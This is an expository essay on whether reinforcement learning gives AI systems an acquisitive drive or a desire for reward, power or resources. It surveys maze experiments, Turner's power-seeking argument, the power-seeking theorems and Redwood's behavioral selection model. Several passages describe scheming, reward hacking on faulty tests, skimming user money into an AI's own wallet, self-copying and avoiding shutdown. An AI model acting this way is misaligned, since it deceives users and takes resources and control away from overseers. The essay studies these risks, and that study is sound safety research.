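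The remedy they tested is to choose training levels by regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible score on a level:

regret = best possible return − agent's return

Suppose an agent earns 0.9 on an ordinary level where the best possible return is 0.95, and 0.4 on a surplus level where the best possible is 0.9. Its regret is 0.05 on the first and 0.5 on the second. A program that picks levels with high regret will keep picking surplus levels, even if they are rare, until the agent stops wasting time on them. The designers don't need to know in advance that keys are the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if an agent's worst regret over all possible levels is close to the lowest achievable, the agent will also do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of those levels.

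The researchers tried two versions of the program. One saves the levels with the highest regret and has the agent replay them. The other also makes small random changes to those levels to produce more like them. When the researchers supplied the exact best return for each level, the version that edits levels worked in every game they tried, even when only one level in 100,000 showed the difference between the intended and unintended goals.

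Developers rarely know the best possible return, though, so the researchers also tried estimating it from the highest return the agent had achieved on the level. With this estimate, the editing version did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. When chests are scarce, an agent that collects too many keys rarely gets a high score, even by chance, so its best result is nearly as poor as its usual one. The estimated regret is therefore small even though the agent is doing badly, and the program picks other levels.

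The method needs a correct reward on the unusual levels and a way to produce them. Collecting spare keys also takes the agent time, which lowers its return and creates regret. The method cannot detect useless gathering that doesn't lower the return, such as requests for extra budget on tasks where asking carries no penalty.

Some agents can correct themselves by continuing to learn, but they may do so too late. Shah and colleagues had an agent earn reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As soon as the agent became good at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to leave enough trees standing. In versions where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, it cut down every tree before it could learn this.

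### Goals that survive retraining

If an agent has learned to pursue something useless, training it on a different goal might replace the old one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 agents in their main analysis. Each agent had to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Twelve agents trained on one kind of object. The other 96 trained on one kind and then on a second, which was sometimes the same as the first.

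Brown and Young then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either. They did this for all 276 pairs of 24 kinds of object, with 100 mazes per pair. Some of the colours and shapes were new to the agents. Training had never required the agents to choose between two goals, so they might have chosen haphazardly.

In fact their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

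P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This formula cannot describe an agent that tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. That figure comes from a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

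An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still had a strong preference for blue things and for diamonds, as well as for crosses. Policy gradient training should produce this result, because in the main analysis the maze contained only the new goal during the second round of training, so a lingering preference for blue diamonds did not reduce the agent's reward.

When an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses, its preference for red grew, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. It could already find red crosses fairly well by going for red things, so it had little left to learn about crosses. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that already expects food when it sees a light will learn little about a sound that starts to accompany the light.

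To predict such effects, Brown and Young developed a method they call latent policy gradients. It doesn't simulate the network's 4.8 million weights. Instead, it keeps track of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and applies a policy gradient to those. In a simplified version, an object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and training on an object raises v to a fixed level L:

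change in the value of each feature = (L − v) / 2

Suppose L is 1.4 and every feature starts at zero. Training on red diamonds raises red and diamond to 0.7 each. A red cross is already worth 0.7, so training on red crosses adds only another 0.7, half to red and half to cross. Red ends at 1.05 and cross at 0.35, while diamond stays at 0.7. The agent then values a red diamond at 1.75 and a red cross at 1.4, even though it trained most recently on red crosses.

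The full method lets some features be easier to learn than others, and lets training on one feature affect another. Crosses attracted the agents most and black attracted them least, perhaps because the walls were black too. The method has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all the agents. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for giving every outcome the same probability. A version that used only the last round of training had an error of 0.204, so the earlier round clearly matters. A version that ignored only the order of the rounds did almost as well, at 0.153, so order seems to matter much less overall than the striking cases suggest.

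Brown and Young used one type of network and one type of maze, with a single training run for each agent and no more than two rounds. Reaching an object also brought the reward directly, so the objects were ends rather than means. Still, if early training did make an agent pursue a resource for its own sake, their results give little reason to expect later training on something else to stop it, unless pursuing the resource interfered with the new task.

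### What small networks can show about desire

These experiments show that rewarding only the end can produce an agent that pursues the means even when it is useless. They don't show how often this happens. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, and Langosco and colleagues chose a ratio of keys to chests that made collecting extra keys harmless in training.

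The behaviour is more flexible than a rat's lever pressing. The maze changes every time, so the agent must find a new route to each key, much as a saver who wants money finds another bank when hers closes. A fixed sequence of movements couldn't produce this flexibility, but a simple rule such as "head for the nearest thing that looks like a key" could, if the agent also had a general ability to navigate mazes.

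Consistent choices don't show that an agent desires what it chooses. A moth might consistently fly to the brighter of two lamps, but few people would say it desires light. Shah and colleagues define a goal as something that the agent's behaviour fits, so an agent can have a goal without representing it internally or desiring it.

Langosco and colleagues proposed a more formal measure of whether an agent's path is better explained by a goal or by an arbitrary rule for what to do in each place. In a small grid, the measure gave a probability above 0.999 that a policy heading competently for the wrong square was goal-directed, and only about 0.07 for a policy that got lost. This is a good way to distinguish a misdirected agent from a broken one. But the measure depends entirely on the path, so an agent with a terminal desire for keys and an agent that automatically approaches them would get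 the same result.

The value estimates inside an agent's network can be a misleading guide to its goal. Langosco and colleagues used a training method in which one part of the network chooses actions and another part, the critic, estimates value. In the coin game, the critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there. But when the researchers made a wall that the agent could walk through, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place that the critic rated highest.

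None of these experiments included the stricter test used in research on curiosity, whether an agent will still learn new behaviour to get the means after the means has stopped leading to other rewards. A version for keys would be fairly easy to set up. Researchers could take an agent that overcollects keys, remove the chests, add a switch that releases a key, and continue training. If the agent learned to use the switch, the keys would be working as a reward in themselves, at least for a while. An agent with a critic could learn this, but the effect would probably fade, as it did for the mouse whose lever played the sound but brought no cheese.

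The biggest limitation is that these networks may not understand that the spare keys are useless. A miser knows that she will never spend her savings, and wants them anyway. An agent that chases pictures of keys in the corner of a screen probably doesn't know what its keys are for, so its overcollecting looks more like a mistake than a desire that persists even when the agent knows the keys are useless. Shah and colleagues imagine a more capable system, a scheduling assistant that learned before the pandemic to book Alice's meetings in restaurants. During the pandemic, it knows that she would prefer a video call but tries to persuade her to meet in a restaurant anyway. That would be much better evidence of a terminal desire, but the example is hypothetical, and we can't test it with an agent that sees only a maze.

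## Does rewarding resource gathering on many tasks add up to one general drive?

Developers train a language model on thousands of tasks with a single set of weights. If extra money, computing power or access raises the score on many of those tasks, training might strengthen one tendency to gather them that those tasks share, or a separate tendency for each kind of task. The maze experiments can't show which happens, because each agent learned only one kind of task.

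### What an update strengthens

A policy gradient changes a weight more if that weight has more influence on the action that scored well. If a weight influences actions in many tasks, training on each of those tasks therefore changes it. The made-up example below shows how much difference this can make.

Suppose an agent has ten tasks, and on each one it either gathers a resource first or doesn't. Its chance of gathering on task i is

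P(gather on task i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w + uᵢ))

where w is a weight shared by all the tasks and uᵢ is a weight that only task i uses. All the weights start at zero, so the agent gathers half the time. Gathering earns 1 point and not gathering earns nothing, which makes the expected score 0.5.

When the agent gathers, it scores 0.5 more than expected, and the factor ∇ log π is 0.5 for both weights. When it doesn't gather, both numbers are −0.5, so their product is 0.25 either way. At a learning rate of 0.4, each task adds 0.1 to its own weight and 0.1 to the shared weight. After one pass through all ten tasks, each task weight is 0.1 and the shared weight is 1.0. On an eleventh task it has never seen, the agent will gather 73 per cent of the time, up from 50 before training. On the tasks it trained on, it will gather only slightly more often, 75 per cent of the time.

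The shared weight stays ten times as large as each task weight if training continues. Once the agent gathers resources on 95 per cent of its attempts at the training tasks, it gathers them on 94 per cent of its attempts at a new task.

This general tendency isn't a desire, because the shared weight only makes one action more likely and wouldn't lead the agent to look for another way to get the resource. In a larger network that makes plans, though, many tasks could share a weight that affects how much the network values resources when it compares plans. The same arithmetic would then apply to something much more like a drive to acquire resources.

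The result also depends on the mix of tasks. If gathering lowers the score by 1 point on five of the ten tasks, the pushes on the shared weight cancel and it stays at zero. The task weights move to 0.1 or −0.1, and the agent still gathers half the time on a new task. If gathering helps on seven tasks and hurts on three, the shared weight reaches 0.4 and the agent gathers 60 per cent of the time on a new task.

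Most real tasks contain clues about whether they need the resource. Suppose the agent has an input x that is 1 when the task needs the resource and −1 when it doesn't, and let c be the weight on that input:

P(gather on task i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w + uᵢ + cxᵢ))

When gathering helps on five tasks and hurts on the other five, all ten now raise c, which reaches 1.0 after one pass. The agent gathers on 73 per cent of new tasks that need the resource and 27 per cent of those that don't. It has learned a conditional rule that works on new tasks, and it behaves roughly as an agent with an instrumental desire would.

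If all ten tasks need the resource, w and c both rise to 1.0. On a new task that doesn't need it, x is −1, so w and c cancel and the agent gathers half the time, as it did before training. If x were 0 on such tasks instead, the same training would leave the agent gathering on 73 per cent of them. The training tasks can't determine which happens, because that depends on how the network represents need, which researchers seldom know for a real network.

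Adding tasks where gathering a surplus doesn't affect reward would not weaken the tendency to gather, for the same reason that such tasks don't train away a request for useless budget. Tasks where gathering slightly lowers reward would weaken it, but slowly. If gathering lost a tenth of a point on each of these tasks, it would take a hundred of them to cancel the initial push from ten tasks where it earned a full point.

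### Turner's argument for intrinsic power-seeking

In 2024 Alex Turner, who helped to develop shard theory, argued that AI systems might come to seek power for its own sake, in addition to any use they have for it. His argument has six premises:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. This process will reinforce behaviours that complete tasks reliably, and those behaviours will generalize.
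3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI will complete these tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce its power-seeking actions again and again.
6. There is a decent chance that the reinforced parts of the network will put a priority on power for the AI's own sake, and not only for the user's benefit.

Turner concludes that there is a decent chance the AI will seek power for itself when it can. Another version of the argument makes this conclusion likely.

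Developers set up AI systems to work on their own and reinforce whatever completes the task, but how far the reinforced behaviour generalizes is less certain. In the example above, that depended on the mix of tasks and on how the agent represented need.

Many tasks involve seeking power only if power includes very ordinary things, such as Turner's examples of reserving computing time and negotiating a deal. A model that fixes a bug may need permission to read a file. That permission is a small amount of power, but it has little in common with wealth or control over people. If the network represents file access as unrelated to wealth or control over people, rewarding the model for getting access will do little to strengthen a desire for either.

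The model also has to try a power-seeking method before training can reinforce it. On some tasks, the developer fixes the budget and the tools, so there is nothing to gather. On others, the model can succeed with what it has. If it does seek power and scores well, training almost automatically reinforces that behavior. But training will also discourage gathering resources wherever it wastes time or breaks a rule that the scoring checks.

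The weakest step is from reinforced actions to a desire for the AI's own power. It assumes that the AI would want power as an end, and for itself rather than for its user. Since a policy gradient doesn't depend on motives, reward neither prevents nor favours the desire Turner is worried about. Turner recognises the problem and hopes for feedback that depends on what happens inside the network.

It is particularly unclear why the AI would want power for itself. A model that asks for budget in training normally spends it on the task. It is rewarded for getting money into the project's account, and it has no account of its own. The obvious generalization would be to like well-funded projects. The model might still have picked up selfish ambition from the people and fictional machines it read about in pretraining, but then rewarding it for gathering resources would not be the original cause.

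Turner made up two cases to illustrate the danger. In the milder one, an AI reserves a little more computing power than it needs, bargains too aggressively, and skims some of the user's earnings into its own Bitcoin wallet. Turner regards the first two behaviors as more of a statistical bias. The shared weight in the example could produce such a bias, but skimming money requires far more, because the AI has to distinguish its own money from the user's and prefer its own. In the more serious case, the AI copies itself to other computers and tells itself that a backup is in the user's interest. Turner compares this to motivated reasoning in people, and thinks the AI might still sincerely care about humans.

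The writer Gwern replied that he couldn't see how this differed from ordinary instrumental power-seeking. He argued that an agent that faces unpredictable requests should keep something in reserve, just as people buy insurance without knowing what will go wrong. According to another commenter's paraphrase, Turner answered that he meant an AI that seeks power even when no broader plan calls for it.

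Gwern is right that watching an AI keep a reserve in everyday work can't show whether it is being prudent or has a terminal desire for resources. The difference would show if the AI learned for certain that the reserve was useless, because an AI that was only being prudent would then stop adding to it. Another commenter suggested a third possibility: gathering has worked so often that the AI overestimates how useful resources will be, and so gathers too much. This would be a mistake rather than a terminal desire, and good evidence should correct it.

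Turner also compares power-seeking with sycophancy. Human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings teaches models to flatter people. Sycophancy shows that training can spread an unwanted tendency across many topics. But a rater's approval matters on nearly every rated answer, so almost all rated answers reinforce flattery, whereas gathering resources helps on some tasks and wastes effort on others.

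He made two predictions about systems built within three years. The first was that agents would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals. This is a weak test, because pretraining on human writing about power could have the same effect. The second was that agents would seek power in unfamiliar situations without any apparent larger plan. That would be better evidence, especially if researchers first made sure that the agents knew the power was useless.

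### Does training strengthen the reasons behind an action?

Turner's argument is more convincing if training strengthens an AI's reasons for an action along with the action itself. Azarbal and colleagues tested this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, programming problems with tests, one of which expected the wrong answer. The model could pass that test only with a hack, meaning code written to produce the wrong answer for that particular input.

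The team first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to treat some inputs as special cases, and it hacked 28 per cent of the time. They sampled ten answers to each problem and threw out the hacks, which left 146 honest answers, each with the reasoning the model had written before its code. They then trained the model on these answers, leaving out the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

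The trained model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind, even though every answer it had trained on was honest. When the instruction was left in during training, hacking fell. The most likely explanation is the reasoning in the honest answers. Half mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent noted that a test was wrong. In one answer, the model considered working around the wrong tests but then wrote correct code. Training on such text seems to have made the model think about hacking more often, and sometimes do it.

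Training on the same answers also made GPT-4o, a larger model, hack more. It made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini hack less, but both had hacked a lot to begin with, and they still hacked more than they did after training with the instruction left in. The effect therefore doesn't depend entirely on hidden quirks in GPT-4o-mini's writing that only a copy of the same model would pick up. However, the experiments didn't include a model trained on the code alone, without the reasoning, which would have been the clearest way to check whether the reasoning was responsible.

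Turner, who suggested the original idea, counts the result as support for his view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. A commenter pointed out that written reasoning is different from the network's internal computation. Training on text strengthens the computation that most easily produces it, which may not be the one that produced it originally. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can strengthen a line of reasoning, but weaker evidence that it strengthens a motive.

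If a similar effect occurs with resources, what training strengthens depends largely on how the model reasons when it gathers them. Suppose it works out that a job needs forty machines and asks for forty. Training will then make it more likely to work out what a job needs. If it reasons that spare machines are always worth having and asks for eighty, training will strengthen that idea instead, as long as the extra forty don't lower its score.

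### One possible goal among many

In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) tries to predict the goals of Agent-3, an imagined AI that can do all the work of a research engineer. Agent-3 might adopt the goals in its developers' written instructions, the goals they intended, or a distorted version of either. It might also pursue reward itself, or proxies that correlated with reward during training.

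Kokotajlo includes among the proxies what he calls instrumentally convergent goals, such as knowledge, power and resources, which are useful for almost any other goal. He considers the possibility that an AI would want these as ends. An AI might develop curiosity because learning is often useful, a drive to accumulate resources because they are often useful, and even something like boredom because repetitive situations are often traps. The drive to accumulate is very close to what this reference calls an acquisitive drive.

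Kokotajlo objects that such goals are "somewhat specific, compared to all other proxies". An enormous number of things correlate with reward in training, and resources are only one of them. He imagines an AI that played thousands of video games early in training and came to like making score counters go up. If someone added a score counter to its Slack workspace, it might neglect its work to try to raise the score.

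One reply to the objection is that resources help on many kinds of task, while score counters appear mainly in games. But by the same reasoning, training should favour even broader goals, such as completing the task. If gathering helps on seven tasks out of ten and hurts on three, its shared weight reaches 0.4 after one pass. A shared weight for doing what the task asks would reach 1.0 if that earned a point every time. Once the agent succeeds on nearly every attempt, its scores rarely beat expectations, so training does little more to strengthen a liking for resources. Brown and Young's agents similarly learned little about crosses when they could already find red crosses by their colour.

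Kokotajlo and one colleague put the chance that proxies would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's goals at 50 per cent, and a second colleague put it at 80 per cent. These figures cover proxies of every kind, so each forecaster's estimate for a drive to accumulate resources could be much lower. An AI can have several goals, so the estimates for different kinds of goal need not add up to 100 per cent. The forecasters also describe themselves as extremely uncertain.

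Kokotajlo and his colleagues were more confident that Agent-3 would pursue different goals in different circumstances, putting the probability at 80, 90 and 80 per cent. If they are right, even an AI that sometimes wants resources for their own sake may not want them in all circumstances.

### Rules for familiar tasks

Kokotajlo describes a small network trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. The network learned to head for that corner and to go for the cheese only after getting there. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went straight past it. A rule for gathering resources could be similarly task-specific. For example, a model might reserve extra machines only when a job involves training another model.

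An AI with task-specific rules for gathering resources should miss some chances to gather them. It might hoard machines in research jobs but overlook an easy way to make money in a negotiation. An AI with a general drive to acquire resources would be more likely to notice both.

Training tends to produce separate rules when gathering resources is useful on only some tasks and superficial clues are enough to identify those tasks. A rule that depends on the layout of a request form, for example, will fail if the layout changes. Developers who vary such details will discourage narrow rules, but the more general replacement could be either a drive to gather resources or an ability to work out when they are needed.

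### Planning instead of wanting

A capable model may not need to store either a rule or a desire. If its input shows that a job needs forty machines and that the model already has fifty, it can infer that requesting more is pointless.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point about the agents that collected useless keys. He argues that a simple agent trained on one game may well come to want keys, but that any current language model can explain why it is a mistake to collect them and ignore the chests. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it said no, because the game gave points only for opening chests.

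GPT-4o's answer shows that it understood the mistake, which the maze agents probably didn't. But misers can also explain what is wrong with miserliness, and GPT-4o had not spent weeks training on games where collecting keys led to rewards. Its answer is therefore weak evidence of what it would do after such training.

A stronger reason to expect planning is that training has little to reinforce in a model that already plans well. In the example with ten tasks, each task's push on the shared weight is 0.4 × p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the agent gathers. When p is 0.5, the push is 0.1. If a model can already work out when to gather, and does so on 99 per cent of the attempts where it helps, the push is about 0.004, which is 25 times smaller. A long training run could still build up a bias, but much more slowly.

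Planning takes time, however, so a model that grabs resources without planning might score higher on tasks where speed counts and resources nearly always help. Planning is also least reliable when the benefits of a resource are delayed or hard to trace, which is where a desire for the means is most useful, according to the evolutionary models. Influence over people or other AI systems might be more likely than a budget to become a terminal desire, because the benefits of a budget are usually easy to see, while the benefits of influence on a long task can come late and have many possible causes.

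### What the power-seeking theorems are about

Several mathematical results about AI and power concern means that are useful for many goals. They don't require the agent to want those means for their own sake, so they aren't evidence for an acquisitive drive. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves the best known of these results. It examines how an agent that maximizes its reward perfectly would tend to behave if we didn't know its reward function. Some researchers had objected that AI agents need not have human-like instincts for power, but the theorems don't assume such instincts.

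Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s to begin with, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite when the agent cares a lot about the distant future.

Suppose a patient agent comes to a fork. The left path leads to A, where the agent must stay forever. The right path leads to a junction, where it can choose to stay forever at B or C. If the reward at each place is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the power at A is 1/2 and the power at the junction is 2/3. Each of the three places is equally likely to be the best, so going right is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

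The theorems extend this reasoning to much larger worlds. If one state offers at least the same options as another, ignoring how they are labelled, it gives the agent at least as much power under most rearrangements of the rewards. Under some further conditions, moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be optimal. Being switched off usually leaves an agent with no options, so avoiding it is better under most rearrangements.

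Even perfect agents don't always choose the move that leads to more power, because gaining power can be a detour. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* describes a small world in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second move is more likely to be optimal.

The agent at the fork goes right only because it might want B or C. If someone blocked the roads to both, it would have no reason to go to the junction, so its desire to get there is instrumental. Turner has since added disclaimers to the paper because it treats the reward function as the agent's goal, which he now considers a misconception about how training works.

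In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) proves a more general version that doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent cares about three possible outcomes and can try to bring about any one of them. With a small budget, the outcome it chooses happens with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. With a large budget, those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05. Tarsney's result implies that any rational agent with a preference among the outcomes will choose the large budget. If the agent values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, it would even accept up to a one-in-three risk of ending up with an unwanted outcome in order to get the large budget, because 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6. An agent can therefore take large risks to get resources without wanting them for their own sake.

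But the theorem doesn't help much in predicting how an AI will behave, because most real choices involve trade-offs. If an AI has to choose between more money and more time, each option makes some goals easier and others harder. Tarsney proves that no measure of power that is useful for all goals can rank every pair of options. He thinks the results are more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because that much power would leave few goals out of reach.

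Thorstad objects to the assumption that agents will pursue whatever would help them achieve a goal. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In another paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he applies the same reasoning to shutdown. Staying switched on might serve one of an AI's goals but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. To predict what the AI will do, one has to know all its goals and how much weight it gives each.

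Thorstad also doubts that counting rearrangements of an agent's rewards shows how it is likely to behave. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if those values were swapped, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become a robber. Thorstad makes the same point about AI by imagining that the state of being switched off is replaced with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. The theorems would then imply that most reward functions favour counting sheep forever. A sensible agent would see that these states are much the same, so the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

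Thorstad's criticism is persuasive when applied to the theorems, because they don't model how training produces goals. They help explain why gathering resources would be useful on many tasks, which is one premise of Turner's later argument. But they can't show whether an AI trained on those tasks would come to want resources for their own sake.

In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to extend the theorems to trained agents. They considered only goals consistent with what an agent did in training, and assumed it was equally likely to end up with any of them. Turner objected that this assumption doesn't describe how networks like language models learn. Krakovna agreed that it was a strong assumption and said the work wasn't intended to apply to language models. The example with ten tasks gives another reason to doubt that all such goals are equally likely. Ten separate rules would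 have fitted the training just as well as one general tendency to gather, but the weight for the general tendency grew ten times as fast.

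## What if training produces an AI that pursues reward itself?

An AI that wanted a high score could do well on thousands of tasks without caring about the tasks or wanting resources for their own sake. Such a reward-seeker would gather money or machines when it expected them to raise its score and ignore them otherwise.

Suppose a developer trains an AI on 100 programming tasks, each worth one point. On ten of them, the test is faulty and accepts only a wrong answer. On another thirty, requesting extra machines wastes time and lowers the score on each by 0.2 points. An AI that wants to write correct code, and requests machines only when it needs them, scores 90. An AI that wants a high score but also likes having machines, and requests them every time, scores 94. An AI that wants only a high score gets 100.

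Training tends to push an AI towards the behaviour that scores highest, but only if the AI sometimes tries it. A faulty test might give 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to the right one. If the AI writes the wrong answer on a tenth of its attempts, its expected score is 0.1. Those attempts score 0.9 more than expected and the honest ones score 0.1 less, so a policy gradient strengthens whatever led the AI to write the wrong answer. That could be a desire for a high score or a narrow rule about copying the answer in the test. If the AI never writes the wrong answer, every attempt scores 0, as expected, and training doesn't push it towards either answer.

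The case for the broader desire is that it helps on every task, so it should grow faster than a liking for machines, which helps on only some, as in the earlier example with ten tasks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) expect further training to make models more reward-seeking, because working out what the grader (the program or model that scores the AI's output) will reward scores well in many settings.

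This argument is stronger against a drive to gather resources than against a desire to do the task properly. An AI with that drive loses points wherever gathering is wasteful, but an AI that wants to write correct code loses points only where the tests are faulty. If the graders were always accurate, a reward-seeker would score no better than the AI that wants to write correct code.

A reward-seeker might still pursue resources on a large scale, but it would want them only as a means to reward. If it thought it could take over the process that assigns its reward, computing power and access would help it do so.

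### Turner's case against reward as the goal

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training probably wouldn't make reward an AI system's main goal, and two years later he argued that it might make AI systems want power for its own sake. In the 2022 work, he defined a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. A human reward optimizer would rather have the brain's reward signal without pizza than pizza without the signal. By this definition, an agent can be a reward optimizer without any explicit idea of reward.

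Turner's main point was that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" by strengthening the computations that led to it. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash and cans while it works, so each press strengthens the computations that lead from seeing trash to grabbing it. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, which would make it more inclined to press the button again, but nothing in its training has made it want that.

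He also rejected the argument that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected for fitness but produced people who want other things. And if an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and that goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

A clever agent might even avoid reward to protect the goals it already has. Turner imagined an agent that had earned 1 point at a time for raspberries and could now earn 100 for a blueberry at the end of a maze. If it foresaw that getting the blueberry would make it want blueberries instead, it might stay out of the maze so that training couldn't reinforce getting the blueberry. A commenter replied that an agent with this much foresight would also foresee the larger reward and go for it, but that assumes the agent wants reward, which is the point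 in dispute. However, the agent would need a lot of control over what it tries to protect its goals this way, and developers usually choose an AI's training tasks and have it make many attempts at each.

### Christiano's and Gwern's objections

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought Turner had overstated his case. He wrote that if a system understands the world well, it will tend to score better by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should usually come to favour the first approach. Turner had asked for a mechanism that would produce reward optimizers, and Christiano replied that a better score is already a strong reason to expect one outcome of training over another, though not proof. He also doubted that people are a good precedent, since human brains seem to do much more than learn from reward.

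Christiano and Turner disagreed most about whether an AI would ever come across reward-seeking. Christiano pointed out that scores rarely match the intended task perfectly, so an AI will encounter cases where the two differ without looking for them. Turner answered that a network learns to represent what it needs for its decisions. To get through a maze, it has to tell exits from walls, but it doesn't have to represent where the computer stores the reward in memory.

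Turner's answer is convincing for an agent that sees only a maze, but much less so for a language model, which has learned about graders and tests from text before it receives any reward. Turner conceded this in December 2025, writing that in 2022 he hadn't understood that language models would start reinforcement learning with a concept of reward, and that training could therefore strengthen thoughts about it.

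In 2023 Turner limited his claim to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly without building a model of the world to plan with. Gwern objected that the claim fails even for these methods, because they can produce a network that learns from reward by itself. His example, in an answer to the LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), is a slot machine with two arms, of which only the left pays well. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left arm. If someone stops the training and swaps the arms, the network keeps pulling the left one forever.

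A network that receives its past rewards as an input, by contrast, changes arms after a few failures, although its weights are fixed. Suppose the good arm gives a reward on 80 per cent of pulls and the bad one on 20 per cent. Each failure then multiplies the odds of a swap between the arms by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If those odds start at 1 to 99, they are 64 to 99 after three failures in a row and 256 to 99 after four, so an ideal learner changes arms after the fourth. Gwern argued that training would favour a network that approximates this calculation.

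The example shows that policy gradient training can produce something that pursues reward. But a slot machine offers only reward, so the network never has to choose between reward and completing a task, the choice in Turner's definition. The network also has to see its rewards. A language model at work usually sees no score, although it may see test results that stand in for one.

### Does reward hacking settle the question?

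Language models often reward hack, which means they score well through unintended solutions, for example by writing a program that only returns the answers in the test. Many people took this as evidence that Turner had been wrong. In December 2025 he replied that the term "reward hacking" covers two different behaviours. One is finding a solution the developer didn't intend. The other is trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function to always return the highest possible number. He thought almost everything researchers had seen was of the first kind.

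Turner did not think that a model's written reasoning could settle whether it pursues reward as an end. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating the way AIs talk in its training text.

Turner's distinction is useful, but he seems to have made his claim easier to defend. A program that only returns the answers in the test gets reward without completing the task. By his 2022 definition, an agent that reliably chooses reward over the task in this way is a reward optimizer. The criteria he proposed in 2025 are stricter. The system must choose reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, as a result of ordinary reinforcement learning, and must also try to influence the reward signal itself. He predicted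 that nobody would train such a system unintentionally. Still, he considered reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022, partly because models are trained on so many stories in which smart AIs chase reward.

The distinction matters less for resources. Whether an AI wants its tests to pass or its reward to increase, it would have no use for spare machines that didn't help with either.

### The behavioral selection model

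In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research offered a way to compare these possibilities, called the behavioral selection model. It starts from cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions, sometimes only in certain situations. A pattern has a lot of influence if the AI would often act differently without it. Training changes each pattern's influence according to the behaviour that pattern causes.

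To predict whether a pattern will gain influence, we can work out which actions it causes and whether those actions raise the reward. If they do, reinforcement strengthens the pattern, and it will have more influence when the developer deploys the AI. If the pattern pursues a goal, a shortcut is to ask whether achieving the goal, or doing what achieves it, also raises the reward.

Suppose an AI wants a high number in the file where the developer logs its rewards. If it can edit the file, it will, and training won't strengthen the desire, because the edit doesn't affect the reward used in training. If it can't edit the file, it has to pass the tests to raise the number, and training then strengthens the desire just as it would strengthen a desire for reward. So the same goal can gain or lose influence depending on what the AI can do.

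Several very different motives do equally well by this standard. In the example with 100 tasks, a reward-seeker, a schemer and an AI with a mixture of narrow motives all score 100. A schemer wants something it can get only after training, such as lasting power, and earns a high score so that developers will deploy it with its goals unchanged. The AI with narrow motives might want to write correct code, to copy the expected answer when a test is faulty, and to request machines on the kinds of task where they help. The AI that only wants to write correct code scores 90, so flawed tests put the motive the developer intended at a disadvantage.

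An acquisitive drive could fit into this model in two ways. An AI might like gathering resources on coding tasks because this eventually leads to reward. That motive doesn't produce the highest score by itself, so the AI would also need motives that stop it when gathering is wasteful. Or the AI might want power over the long term, and comply during training to get it. That AI might gather nothing extra until developers deployed it, so they would learn little from its restraint in training.

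Reward could also be a means that becomes an end. A schemer wants reward only because it leads to deployment. But Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that if all it has to do in training is earn reward, its other motives might fade from disuse until it is just a reward-seeker. This is close to Mill's account of the miser, with reward in place of money. It is only a conjecture, and the schemer's original goal might survive if it kept using that goal to decide what to do.

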